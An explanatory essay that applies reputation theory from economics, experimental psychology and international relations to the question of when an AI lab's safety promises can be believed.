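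A strong reputation protects an actor from the consequences of a single lapse, and this protection eventually destroys the reputation. Suppose an inspector finds fault with 10 percent of kept promises and 70 percent of broken ones, and that observers expect an opportunist to break its promise every time. If observers are 50 percent confident that the actor is committed to its promises, one bad report lowers their confidence to 12.5 percent. If they are 99.9 percent confident, it falls only to 99.3 percent, because they attribute the report to the inspector's error. A lab with that strong a reputation could cut a safety test short and lose almost none of their trust. It will then be tempted to do so again, and over a long enough time the bad reports accumulate until observers recognize it as an opportunist. As Cripps and colleagues explain, this wouldn't happen with perfect monitoring, where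 the first deviation could bring immediate punishment.

Their theorem doesn't contradict the payoff floor, which Fudenberg and Levine later extended to noisy monitoring. The floor is on a player's average payoff from the first round onward, and discounting gives the early rounds most of the weight. Reputation may disappear only long after those rounds. The theorem doesn't specify when, and the AI industry may be too young for its labs to be near that point. The incentive for small lapses is the more immediate worry, and it is strongest for the labs that people trust most.

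A reputation can last if observers never become completely sure of it. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputations need some way to renew uncertainty about the player's type. Wolitzky cites work by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson in which a new type has a small, constant chance of replacing the old one each round. Even a low chance of replacement restores the long-run incentive to behave well, because the player must keep showing observers which type it is. A change of chief executive might have this effect at a lab. The old record would be weaker evidence about the new management, but they would have more reason to add to it.

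### When good actors behave badly to look good

Reputation can also give an honest actor a reason to do the wrong thing. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, constructed a case in which this incentive destroys all the value of the relationship, and Wolitzky's *Lecture 10* (2024) works through it. A mechanic serves a series of motorists, and each car is equally likely to need a cheap tune-up or a new engine. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Motorists know which repairs the mechanic has done before, but not what those cars needed.

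By chance, a good mechanic may have to replace many engines in a row. Suppose that after 100 replacements motorists would conclude that he is bad and stop coming. After 99, a good mechanic will do a tune-up on the next car even if it needs an engine, because a tune-up proves that he isn't the bad type. Motorists can foresee this, so they stop coming after 99. The mechanic then has the same motive after 98, and so on back to the first motorist. If he is patient enough, and motorists would always hire a mechanic they knew to be good, nobody hires him, however unlikely it was that he was bad. Patience, which supported good conduct in the earlier models, therefore makes matters worse here. If the right repair is worth 1 and the wrong one −2 to both the mechanic and the motorist, "patient enough" means a discount factor above 0.75.

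An AI lab could face a similar problem if outsiders see whether it releases a model but not what its safety tests found. Suppose a careful lab has released ten models in a row because all ten were safe. To avoid looking like a lab that releases everything, it might hold back an eleventh that is just as safe, or add a restriction that protects nobody. Users would lose a useful product, and observers would learn less from the lab's future restraint, since some of it would be for show.

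Two features of the model limit this worry. The trouble arises because motorists see the repair but not the reason for it, so a lab that lets outsiders examine its test results should have less need for gestures. Ely and Välimäki also show that such losses can be avoided when all the parties have long-run objectives. A motorist who expected to return could accept a risky visit in order to learn from it. Regulators and large customers are in that position more often than individual users. Adding mechanics who are committed to always making the right repair helps less than one might expect. According to work by Ely, Fudenberg and Levine that Wolitzky summarises, when both types are rare, the committed mechanics must greatly outnumber the bad ones before trust returns.

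### Building a name in order to spend it

An opportunist may keep its promises for years because it plans to profit from a breach later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. Because only actions can show that such a person is reliable, even an untrustworthy one benefits from giving good service for a time. The paper also describes when that person would then gain by betraying the trust. A good record can increase this temptation for an AI lab, because a trusted lab may get lighter supervision or more sensitive contracts, and so have more to gain from a breach.

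Commitment types may not exist among companies with investors and competitors. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, dropped them from the model and assumed that every seller would gain from cheating a buyer who trusts it, though honesty costs some sellers less than others. Sellers can still benefit because buyers don't know which kind they face. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, sellers with higher costs build up a reputation, use up some of it by cheating, and then rebuild it. How often they serve buyers honestly depends on how much cheating buyers will tolerate. If a buyer loses three times as much from being cheated as it gains from honest service, it will trust a seller only if it expects honest service at least 75 percent of the time. In the equilibria that are best for the seller, all but the lowest-cost and highest-cost sellers provide honest service almost exactly that often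 over the long run.

Short memories change the timing of such breaches. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz that Wolitzky describes, observers can see only a limited number of past rounds, and they trust the player more the longer it has gone without exploiting anyone. An opportunist always exploits them once its visible record is completely clean, when they trust it most, then rebuilds the record and does it again.

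Results like these depend on exactly what observers can see. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, Pei (2024) assumed that observers know how many times the player took each action in the last K rounds, but not the order. In the class of games Pei studied, a patient player can secure nearly its full commitment payoff even if K is 1, and it never gains by damaging its reputation and restoring it later. But observers are guaranteed close to their best possible payoff only if K is below some cutoff, so longer records can allow worse outcomes for the people who consult them.

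More information may also do little good if people mostly copy one another. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) models buyers who each see all earlier buyers' choices but only a few of the seller's past acts. These buyers can learn so slowly that a patient seller gains almost nothing from honest conduct, and showing them a few more past acts need not help. Businesses choosing an AI supplier may be in a similar position, since they can easily see which models other firms use but seldom whether a lab kept a particular safety promise. Pei found that inspecting a small random share of the products on sale could restore the seller's incentive to be honest, provided that inspectors certify good products and nobody can forge the certificate or attach it to a bad one. Telling buyers only which inspected products had failed did not work.

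## Why is someone who acts on principle trusted more than someone who calculates each time?

A lab that has only had to keep easy promises gives observers little to judge it by, but they may still learn something from how it makes decisions. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of asking colleagues to proofread a paper. People are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once and suspicious of one who first asks how long it is. Both may read it, but the one who asked might have refused a longer paper.

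Principled consistency means following a rule stated in advance in every case it covers, without recalculating whether doing so is beneficial this time. Someone who does recalculate can still choose to cooperate, so principled consistency can be an advantage only if other people notice the recalculating and respond to it.

### The envelope game

Hoffman and his co-authors turned this idea into a two-player game. In each round, player 1 receives a sealed envelope containing the amount she would earn by defecting in that round. The amount is low with probability p and high otherwise. She chooses whether to open the envelope, and then she cooperates or defects. Player 2 sees both choices and decides whether to leave. If player 2 stays, another round follows with probability w.

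The payoffs below are an illustration that fits the paper's assumptions, with p = 0.9 and w = 0.8.

| Player 1's choice | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | a = 1 | b = 1 |
| Defects when temptation is low | c₁ = 2 | d = −12 |
| Defects when temptation is high | c₂ = 11 | d = −12 |

If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 stays, player 1 earns a/(1 − w) = 5 over the whole relationship. Suppose player 2 doesn't mind if she looks in the envelope, and leaves only after she defects. Player 1 then cooperates when the envelope shows 2, because the relationship is worth more than that, but defects and takes the money when it shows 11. On average she earns about 7.1 and player 2 loses about 1.1, so player 2 should leave such a partner at the first opportunity.

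Now suppose that player 2 leaves as soon as player 1 opens an envelope. If player 1 looks, she might as well defect whatever she finds, because the relationship is over either way. Defecting earns her 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.9 on average. If she leaves the envelope sealed and cooperates, she and player 2 each earn 5.

The general conditions are short. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if

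a/(1 − w) ≥ pc₁ + (1 − p)c₂

while cooperating despite looking requires

a/(1 − w) ≥ c₂

A player who doesn't look can be trusted if she values the relationship more than her average temptation, whereas one who looks must value it more than her largest. In the example, the relationship is worth 5, the average temptation is 2.9 and the largest is 11, so only the player who doesn't look can be trusted. This holds for any w between about 0.66 and 0.91. Below that range the relationship is too short to sustain cooperation, and above it looking does no harm. Looking would also do no harm if defection hurt player 2 less. If d were −5 instead of −12, player 2 would gain on average even from a partner who defects whenever the temptation is high.

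As in other repeated games, mutual distrust is always an equilibrium too. Hoffman and his co-authors also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, starting from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies for each of 50 values of a. In these simulations, cooperation without looking could emerge wherever the equations allow it. This suggests people could acquire the habit by learning or imitation without understanding why it works.

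The result depends on player 1 being unable to look in secret. Hoffman and his co-authors think this is realistic for people, who give themselves away by hesitating or by the questions they ask. It is much less realistic for a company, which can secretly commission a forecast of what a broken promise would earn. Executives at a frontier lab can hardly avoid knowing what a new model is worth. They might come closest to not looking by letting a safety committee block releases without seeing sales figures. Outsiders would then need evidence that management never overrules the committee.

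Someone can act on principle and still consider some consequences. Hoffman and his co-authors suggest that people want politicians to weigh the deaths a war would cause, but not its effect on their own re-election. By the same reasoning, a lab should study closely what its model could do to the public, but should not let the revenue it would lose influence its decision.

### Do people trust those who don't calculate?

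*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments. One let participants choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them, and the other measured how long they spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Those who cooperated this way were trusted more and were in fact more trustworthy.

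A larger replication gave less clear results. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, recruited 1,306 pairs of people for the experiment on helping. One member of each pair, the helper, had 10 pence and could pay to help the victim of a cheat. Helping could cost anything up to 10 pence, and the helper could check the cost before deciding. The other member then chose how much of another 10 pence to entrust to the helper. The researchers tripled that amount, and the helper decided what share to return.

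Potential helpers checked the cost less often when their partner could see whether they had checked (69 percent) than when the partner could not (78 percent). Those who helped without checking later returned 48.7 percent of the money, against 43.5 percent for those who had checked. But partners entrusted those who helped without checking with only slightly more of their money, 63.4 percent against 60.6 percent. The difference was not statistically significant overall, though it was larger and significant among partners who had understood the game best. Not checking was therefore a better sign of honesty than most partners realised.

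Engeler and Raihani also let people pay to punish someone who had cheated. Those who punished without checking the cost earned no more trust than those who checked. A lab that is quick to condemn its rivals for breaking promises may therefore gain little trust in its own promises.

Observers also seem to discount good behaviour that might be strategic. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, asked people to divide money generously or meanly before a trust game. Generosity was more persuasive when people had not known that the trust game would follow. Labs rarely have that advantage, since they usually know that regulators and customers are watching.

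Other experiments measure how much people trust someone after learning that person's answer to a moral dilemma. In Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, participants read about someone who could push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers. They then learned that one person thought killing is wrong even if it has good consequences (a deontological view), while another thought it is better to save five lives than one (a consequentialist, or utilitarian, view). Among the 195 participants, the person who opposed the sacrifice scored 1.07 standard deviations higher for trustworthiness, a large difference.

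Everett and his co-authors then gave participants money they could entrust to these people. In one version, a switch opened a trapdoor under the stranger, so nobody had to push him.

| Dilemma and stakes | Participants | Share entrusted to someone who refused | Share entrusted to someone who accepted | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, hypothetical money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 0.73 |
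| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Trapdoor, hypothetical money | 101 | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |

The smaller gap in the trapdoor version suggests that part of the distrust was a reaction to physical violence. Participants who would have sacrificed the stranger themselves entrusted about the same amount to both people.

Later work casts doubt on how general the preference is. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) used a dilemma in which venting leaking gas from a military hospital would save several patients but harm a soldier. In the final sample of 930 people, participants who favoured the sacrifice entrusted about 2.7 more credits out of 10 to partners who also favoured it than to partners who opposed it. Participants who opposed the sacrifice entrusted about 1.5 more credits to partners who also opposed it. Most participants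 favoured the sacrifice, so utilitarians received more trust overall. Agreement affected trust far more than any detail of the dilemma that the researchers varied.

Refusing to sacrifice someone may also be a poor guide to how a person behaves with money. In a trust game with real stakes, *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are* (2018) found that observers expected people who refused to be more trustworthy, but those people were no more trustworthy than others. The experiments on checking costs are better evidence about promises because they measure whether someone considers their own gain, while a person's answer to a trolley dilemma also depends on how they feel about killing.

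The largest study in this group, *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), measured trust in political leaders among 23,929 people in 22 countries, using dilemmas about the COVID-19 pandemic. Leaders lost trust when they endorsed harming some people to save more, but gained it when they endorsed giving equal weight to everyone's welfare, including that of people in other countries. Both positions are utilitarian, so people don't object to all calculation. They seem to dislike the kind that could one day justify sacrificing them.

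None of these experiments tested trust in a company. The study of leaders comes closest, because a leader acts for an institution, but participants were judging a person. A company has no involuntary signals like blushing or hesitation, its managers can leave, and its directors have duties to shareholders that make it hard to ignore costs. But it can write its rules down and divide decisions among people with different information, which an individual cannot do. People probably also trust a company more when they agree with its principles. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines integrity as holding to principles that the person doing the trusting finds acceptable. A lab that refuses military work on principle may therefore gain the trust of people who share the principle and lose that of a defence ministry.

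### Principles as assurance to others

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick argues that a principle groups many separate choices together, so that giving in to one temptation comes to stand for giving in to all of them. This makes each lapse matter more to the person who holds the principle. It also gives other people some assurance that this person will resist temptation, so they can make plans that depend on it. But a person who adopts a principle only to reassure others has a reason to drop it once those others have acted on the reassurance. A principle therefore reassures others best if its holder also believes in it for other reasons.

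The economist Robert Frank thought emotions could supply such reasons. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), he argued that feelings such as love and guilt commit people to acts that don't serve their immediate interests, and that others can see these feelings and rely on them. Hoffman and his colleagues point to the criticism that someone could evolve to be in love today and defect tomorrow. They consider their own assumption more realistic because it requires only that people cannot secretly weigh the costs while appearing not to.

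David Gauthier worked out how visible a person's character has to be in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser chooses whatever pays best each time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate in return, even when cheating that person would pay more. In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, let f be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, g the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and h the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. When no cooperation takes place, everyone earns P. The average payoffs are then

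constrained: P + fg(R − P) − (1 − f)h(P − S)

straightforward: P + fh(T − P)

and constraint pays better if

g/h > (T − P)/(R − P) + [(1 − f)/f] × (P − S)/(R − P)

With the earlier payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and half the population constrained, the right-hand side is 2.5. If constrained maximisers always recognise one another, they do better as long as cheats fool them less than 40 percent of the time. If T rises to 11, that limit falls to 18 percent. When only a tenth of the population is constrained, the limits are about 15 percent for T = 5 and 11 percent for T = 11. Observers therefore need to judge character most accurately when temptation is high and principled actors are rare. Anyone judging a promise about advanced AI is in roughly that position.

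Gauthier thought people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Critics reply that the most profitable disposition is to cheat while seeming principled. Frank answers that people's emotions are hard to fake. A company has no such involuntary signals, so it would have to show its disposition in other ways, such as by letting outsiders see how it made past decisions.

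### The charge of rule worship

Derek Parfit raised a deeper objection to Gauthier, arguing that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. J. J. C. Smart had made a similar objection to rules in general in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). He thought it was "rule worship" to obey a rule if one had worked out the consequences, fully trusted one's own impartiality, and knew that breaking the rule this time would do more good. Smart accepted that rules are useful when there is no time to think or when one's judgement is likely to be biased, but he thought they had no authority beyond that.

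This argument depends heavily on the condition about impartiality. A lab deciding whether to release a model has billions of dollars at stake, so it has good reason to doubt its own impartiality, and outsiders have even more reason to doubt it. They also can't tell a sincere calculation from a convenient one. Smart could answer that a lab that calculated properly would count the damage to trust, and so would usually keep its promise. But it would also break the promise whenever nobody was likely to find out. People who knew the lab reasoned this way would trust it only where they could monitor it.

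This reply shows that being known to follow rules is useful, but it doesn't show that following them is right when doing so causes serious harm. That harm may fall on someone other than the rule-follower. Hoffman and his co-authors give bans on euthanasia as a possible example. If people support such bans partly to look trustworthy, they receive the benefit while society bears the harm. A lab could likewise gain a reputation for caution by refusing ever to release a certain kind of medical model, while patients who would have benefited from it go without.

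### Rules against discretion

Economists reached a similar argument for rules by studying inflation. Kydland and Prescott had shown that a well-meaning government free to choose again each year can do worse than one bound by a rule. Robert Barro and David Gordon, in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), asked whether reputation could take the place of a binding rule. In their model, inflation is harmful, but inflation higher than people expected gives the economy a temporary boost. If π is inflation and πᵉ is what people expected, the cost to society in each period is

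½kπ² − m(π − πᵉ)

where k measures the harm from inflation and m the benefit of surprise. A government that decides afresh each period always chooses π = m/k. Suppose this is 8 percent. People learn to expect 8 percent, so the government surprises nobody and the country simply has high inflation. A government that could bind itself would choose zero.

Now suppose the government only announces a target, π*. If it breaks its word, people expect 8 percent in the following period and then give it another chance. The gain from breaking the target is ½k(8 − π*)², and the later loss, with discount factor d, is d × ½k(8² − π*²). The government keeps its word only if

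π* ≥ 8 × (1 − d)/(1 + d)

The lowest believable inflation target is 2 percent when d is 0.6 and about 0.4 percent when d is 0.9. A promise of zero inflation is never believable in this model, because the gain from breaking it comes one period before the equal loss. A longer punishment would make a lower target believable.

A lab faces the same choice between an ideal promise and one it can keep. If it promises never to release a model with any dangerous capability, observers may reasonably expect it to break that promise under pressure. They might believe a promise with a higher threshold, which would then restrain the lab more in practice. Promises about monetary policy are much easier to check, however, because everyone can look up the inflation rate.

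### Bright lines and plausible excuses

A bright line is a rule that leaves little doubt about whether someone has crossed it, such as "no release before an outside laboratory has tested the model". A standard, such as "no release without adequate testing", leaves more to judgement. Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that an understanding that nobody uses poison gas in war is simple, while one that permits some gas raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances.

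In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) model the problem of excuses. People decide whether to contribute to a common task, and some face real hardship that would make contributing wasteful. Others face no hardship but can appear to with probability ε. Observers then decide whom to trust in later dealings. Under a flexible norm, they forgive anyone who seems to have had a good reason for not contributing, while a rigid norm allows no excuses.

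Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent of people contribute when they can and repay trust, while the rest do neither. A fifth of each group faces real hardship, and trusting someone pays only if that person is at least 50 percent likely to repay. If false excuses work one time in ten, the chance that a person with an apparent excuse will repay is

(0.2 × 0.7)/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.63

and observers can afford to be lenient. If false excuses work four times in ten, the chance falls to 0.47, and observers should stop accepting excuses, including true ones.

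A rigid norm also gives opportunists a stronger reason to contribute. If contributing lowers a person's payoff by 0.5 and the next person's trust raises it by 2, a discount factor of 0.25 is enough to make them contribute under a rigid norm. Under a flexible norm in which false excuses work four times in ten, the discount factor must be about 0.42. But a rigid norm also leads to wasteful contributions. In the paper's numerical example, a very patient person in hardship still contributes, giving up 2 to produce a benefit of only 0.75.

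Lie-Panis and his co-authors present no new data, but their model gives a usable rule for choosing between the two norms. Flexibility works better when observers can check excuses or already have good reason to trust the people involved. Many excuses a lab might give for skipping a safety test are hard to check, such as the claim that a rival was about to release something worse. Until outsiders can verify such claims, bright lines seem better for the most important promises.

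Bright-line rules can work badly when circumstances change, because they usually rely on something easy to measure instead of what matters. A lab might promise extra safeguards for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If better methods later produce equally dangerous models with less computing power, the lab can keep its promise while the public loses the protection. The lab could add a general duty to act on unforeseen dangers, or revise the threshold before a case arises, but either change restores some of the discretion that the rule removed.

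A lab can also write a principle so narrow that it never restricts what the lab does. If a lab promised never to sell its models for a purpose no customer wants, observers would learn nothing from seeing it keep that promise. Vague terms can have the same effect if the lab decides for itself what counts as a "catastrophic" risk.

Nozick compared principles to scientific laws, which have to cover more than the cases that inspired them. His comparison suggests a way to test whether a lab's principle constrains it. Observers can ask which of the lab's past profitable decisions the principle would have forbidden, and which plausible future ones it would forbid. If the lab can't name any, the principle is probably empty. A narrow commitment can still be informative. For example, a promise to refuse one particular contract is informative if the customer is likely to offer the contract and the lab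 badly needs the money.

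## Do states gain or lose by their reputation for keeping their word?

States have made promises to each other for centuries, and kept or broken them, so their record is much longer than that of AI companies. Researchers still disagree about how much that record matters, partly because they study two different kinds of reputation. A state has a reputation for resolve if others expect it to carry out its threats and fight rather than give way. It has a reputation for reliability if they expect it to honour its agreements. A government could have one without the other, for example if it never gave way in a dispute but tore up inconvenient treaties. A promise to hold back an AI system depends mostly on reliability. But scholars have concentrated on resolve and neglected other kinds of reputation, as Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) complained in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and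 Credibility in International Security*.

### Does backing down invite new challenges?

President Truman thought a state's reputation mattered, and he justified fighting in Korea partly on the ground that failing to respond would invite aggression elsewhere. Jonathan Mercer questioned this reasoning in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), using the crises over Morocco in 1905–06, Bosnia in 1908–09 and Morocco again in 1911. He drew on a psychological finding that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by character and behaviour they welcome by circumstances. He argued that when a rival backs down, its opponents are pleased, so they attribute the retreat to circumstances and don't expect another next time. When an ally backs down, its partners are disappointed and blame its character. Mercer concluded that a state can get a reputation for weakness among its allies, but hardly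 ever among its adversaries.

Mercer was writing about resolve, but his theory implies that a reputation for restraint would be very hard for a lab to earn among its competitors and easy to lose. If a lab holds back a model, its competitors will welcome this and may attribute it to circumstances, such as a shortage of chips, but they will blame the lab's character if it later breaks its promise.

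Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), also studied resolve. He examined how German leaders judged Britain and France before the Second World War, and how American and British officials judged the Soviet Union in the crises over Berlin (1958–61) and Cuba (1962). In his account, leaders asked whether the opponent had the power to carry out its threat and enough at stake to do so, and paid little attention to its record of keeping its word. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines over West Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials did not dismiss his later threats, because Soviet nuclear forces had grown in the meantime.

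Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that such studies look for reputation at the wrong moment. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used the opponent's record to work out what it cares about, so they discuss its interests rather than its record. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain had chosen to negotiate rather than fight ever since Suez in 1956. A historian who read only the documents written after the invasion would miss that reasoning.

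Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their view with data on 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other and whether the target had recently given way without using force. A retreat counted fully in the year after it happened and lost a tenth of its weight each year after that. They also controlled for military and economic strength, distance, alliances, democracy and the target's number of recent disputes. The table compares countries that had given way or won in the previous year with countries that had not done so for ten years.

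| What the country did in the previous year | Its chance of facing a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Gave way in a dispute | More than doubled |
| Gave way, leaving out challenges from the country it gave way to | About 60 percent higher |
| Gave way over territory | More than 15 times higher for new territorial challenges |
| Fought and won | About a third lower |

*The Credibility Myth Revisited* objects that the study does not measure reputation. The data record what countries did, not what anyone believed about them. A country weakened by a rebellion might give way one year and attract another challenge the next, even if nobody had learned anything about its character. Contested borders could similarly explain part of the very large territorial figure. However, the main result held when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo allowed for fixed differences between pairs of countries, so permanent weakness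 or a lasting feud can't be the whole explanation.

Both sides may be partly right. A state's record could influence whether it gets challenged, but matter less once leaders can observe troop movements and new demands. If AI is similar, a lab's record would do more to prevent a race than to stop one that has already begun.

### What do states lose by breaking agreements?

Alliances are a more direct test of reliability, because each one contains a written promise that may be hard to keep. Brett Ashley Leeds found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that states fulfilled their alliance commitments about 75 percent of the time. An influential earlier count, by Alan Sabrosky in 1980, found only 27 percent. Much of the difference came from checking what each treaty required, since many allies that stayed out of a war had never promised to join that particular war. Any assessment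 of whether AI companies keep their promises also needs to check exactly what each company promised.

States that break alliances seem to have more trouble finding new ones. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, followed pairs of states over time and found that states that had honoured earlier commitments were more likely to form new alliances. A state's alliance record also affected how often it became involved in disputes. Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, using a measure that gives violations less weight as they age.

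Potential partners also consider why a state broke its word. In *How international reputation matters*, LeVeck and Narang found that states were more willing to ally with a country that had defaulted in "harder times", when many others were defaulting too. Defaulting in easier times hurt a country's reputation more, because a reliable ally would have been less likely to do it. *Previous commitments & future promises*, an analysis of 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950, likewise suggested that others forgave unavoidable violations. This leniency makes sense, but it gives every state that breaks a promise a reason to claim that it had no choice.

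Unreliable states can usually still find allies, but on different terms. Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, examined alliances between 1919 and 2001 and found that unreliable states were more likely to end up in alliances with several members, where one member's default matters less. States that signed a two-party alliance with an unreliable partner tended to sign more alliances with others as insurance. They also cite work by Michaela Mattes showing that partners of unreliable states write more precise treaties and set up more joint military institutions. Similarly, an AI lab with a poor record might still be able to join an agreement, but its rivals would probably want stricter verification.

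Government debt gives the clearest measure of what a broken promise costs, because lenders charge countries that have defaulted more interest than their debts and economic growth would justify. Writing in an IMF magazine, the economists Luis Catão and Rui Mano (2015) reported that this premium was larger and lasted longer than earlier studies had suggested. They estimated that, from 1970 to 2014, it was about 4 percentage points when a country first returned to the market and about 2 points five years later. On a debt of $10 billion, 4 points comes to $400 million a year. A government that cannot pay its soldiers might still accept even this substantial penalty.

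In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Michael Tomz used three centuries of lending to test whether governments repaid to protect their reputations or because creditors might otherwise send gunboats, cut off trade or act together to punish them. He concluded that reputation explained repayment better. In his theory, a borrower's reputation changes when it acts contrary to investors' expectations. Argentina kept paying its foreign bondholders through the Depression of the 1930s while most of Latin America defaulted, so investors learned far more about it than they would have from payments in a boom. As with easy and hard promises, an act is informative only if an opportunist would probably not have done it.

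### Would they have done it anyway?

High rates of compliance can be misleading, because states choose which treaties to sign. If 80 of 100 countries already intend to do what a treaty requires, and only those 80 sign, every signatory will comply and no outsider will, even though the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour.

Political scientists have argued over this selection problem using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments which had accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions. She attributed this partly to reputation, since governments complied more when others in their region did. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein used a method that allowed for unobserved reasons to sign and concluded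 that the legal commitment had little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that signatories still restricted payments less than similar countries that had not signed.

A treaty that does not change its signatories' behaviour can still be useful to other states if signing it shows who intends to comply. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats commitment and signalling as two separate ways institutions might influence states. An investor who wants to know which governments will keep payments free of restrictions may not care whether the treaty caused that behaviour or only revealed it.

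The distinction matters much more when circumstances change. A state that complied because it wanted to has given little evidence of whether it will comply when it no longer wants to. Leeds found that states were more likely to violate alliances if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed. AI companies have more freedom than states to choose easy promises, because they write most of their safety commitments themselves.

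### One reputation or several?

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that breaking one treaty usually does much narrower damage to a state's standing than many scholars have assumed. Those scholars thought the damage extended to all the state's treaties. Downs and Jones compare the situation to hiring a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then fails at simple tasks. If you have just met him, you may also decide not to let him look after your house, but if he has done other jobs faithfully for you for years, you will only stop trusting him with computers.

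Their theory starts from the changing costs of keeping an agreement. Suppose a state gains 10 a year from one treaty and 2 from another, and the cost of complying with each rises to 5. The state will keep the first and break the second. Partners in the first treaty have no reason to worry, because they can see that their agreement is worth more to the state. If the cost had risen to 12 and the state had broken the first treaty, partners in the second would have had good reason to expect a breach too. Other states should therefore revise their expectations only for agreements that face similar pressures and that the state values no more than the one it broke.

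A powerful country benefits because its partners usually value their relationship with it highly. They may break agreements with small states and still seem trustworthy to the powerful one. Downs and Jones also distinguish a loss of reputation from deliberate punishment in another area. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry to the World Trade Organization over human rights, but it did not at the same time oppose China's participation in environmental or arms agreements. If it had thought China less reliable in general, it would have cut back cooperation wherever a Chinese breach would hurt the United States most.

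The territorial result in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data fits this theory, because giving way in other kinds of dispute had a much smaller and statistically uncertain effect on territorial challenges. Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, give a reason why reputations might nevertheless need to spread from one relationship to others. If a country that defaults can still save abroad, it can save the money it would have repaid and draw on it in bad years. It then has little need of new loans, so the threat of losing them won't make it repay. It might still repay if a default would also damage its many other relationships of trust.

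Downs and Jones's theory implies that an AI company's long record of protecting customers' data, paying suppliers or publishing test results is weak evidence about whether it would delay a valuable model. The company faces different pressures in keeping those promises, and it may have far less to gain by breaking them than by breaking a promise to delay the model.

### The country or its leader?

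The effect of a state's record on its reputation also depends on whom observers hold responsible for it. If they blame only the leader, a country can restore its reputation by replacing that person. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, predicted that whom observers hold responsible would depend on how much control the leader has.

In their first experiment, 1,804 Americans read about a territorial dispute between countries A and B. Country A had either stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, under the same leader or a different one, and this leader had either "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy. On average, participants put the chance that A would stand firm this time at 80 percent if it had stood firm before and 35 percent if it had backed down.

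When the leader had complete control, country A's record changed participants' estimates by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points if the leader had changed, so about half of the reputation stayed with the country. When the leader was weak, a change of leader made a difference of about 16 points, compared with 23 for a leader with complete control. A second experiment, which described a crisis between the United States and Iran in detail, found the same pattern with smaller effects. Keeping the same leader added 11 points to the effect of past behaviour if that leader was influential and 5 points if not.

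These experiments measured resolve, and the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied historical disputes and found no significant difference between countries that had kept the leader who backed down and those that had replaced him. It seems fairly safe to conclude that some of a country's record survives a change of leader, but how much is less clear. By the same logic, a lab where one founder decides every release would lose more of its record when that founder left than a lab where a board and a safety committee share the decision.

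### Tying hands and sinking costs

A government that doesn't want to rely on its record can back its promise with a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares two such signals, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader who ties hands bears a cost only after failing to follow through, while a leader who sinks costs bears it at once, for instance by mobilising troops.

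Suppose a government could save 10 by abandoning an ally. If voters would then inflict a loss of 12 on it, it has tied its hands and will keep its promise. If it instead spent 12 on weapons beforehand, abandoning the ally would still save it 10, because the 12 is already gone. The spending can only show that the government cared enough to spend the money. One action often does both. For example, stationing soldiers in the ally's territory costs money immediately and makes a later retreat more embarrassing.

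In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, tying their hands or sinking costs. On average they do better by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war by making it hard to back down. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* found in experiments that both kinds of signal could make a threat or promise more credible if the cost was high.

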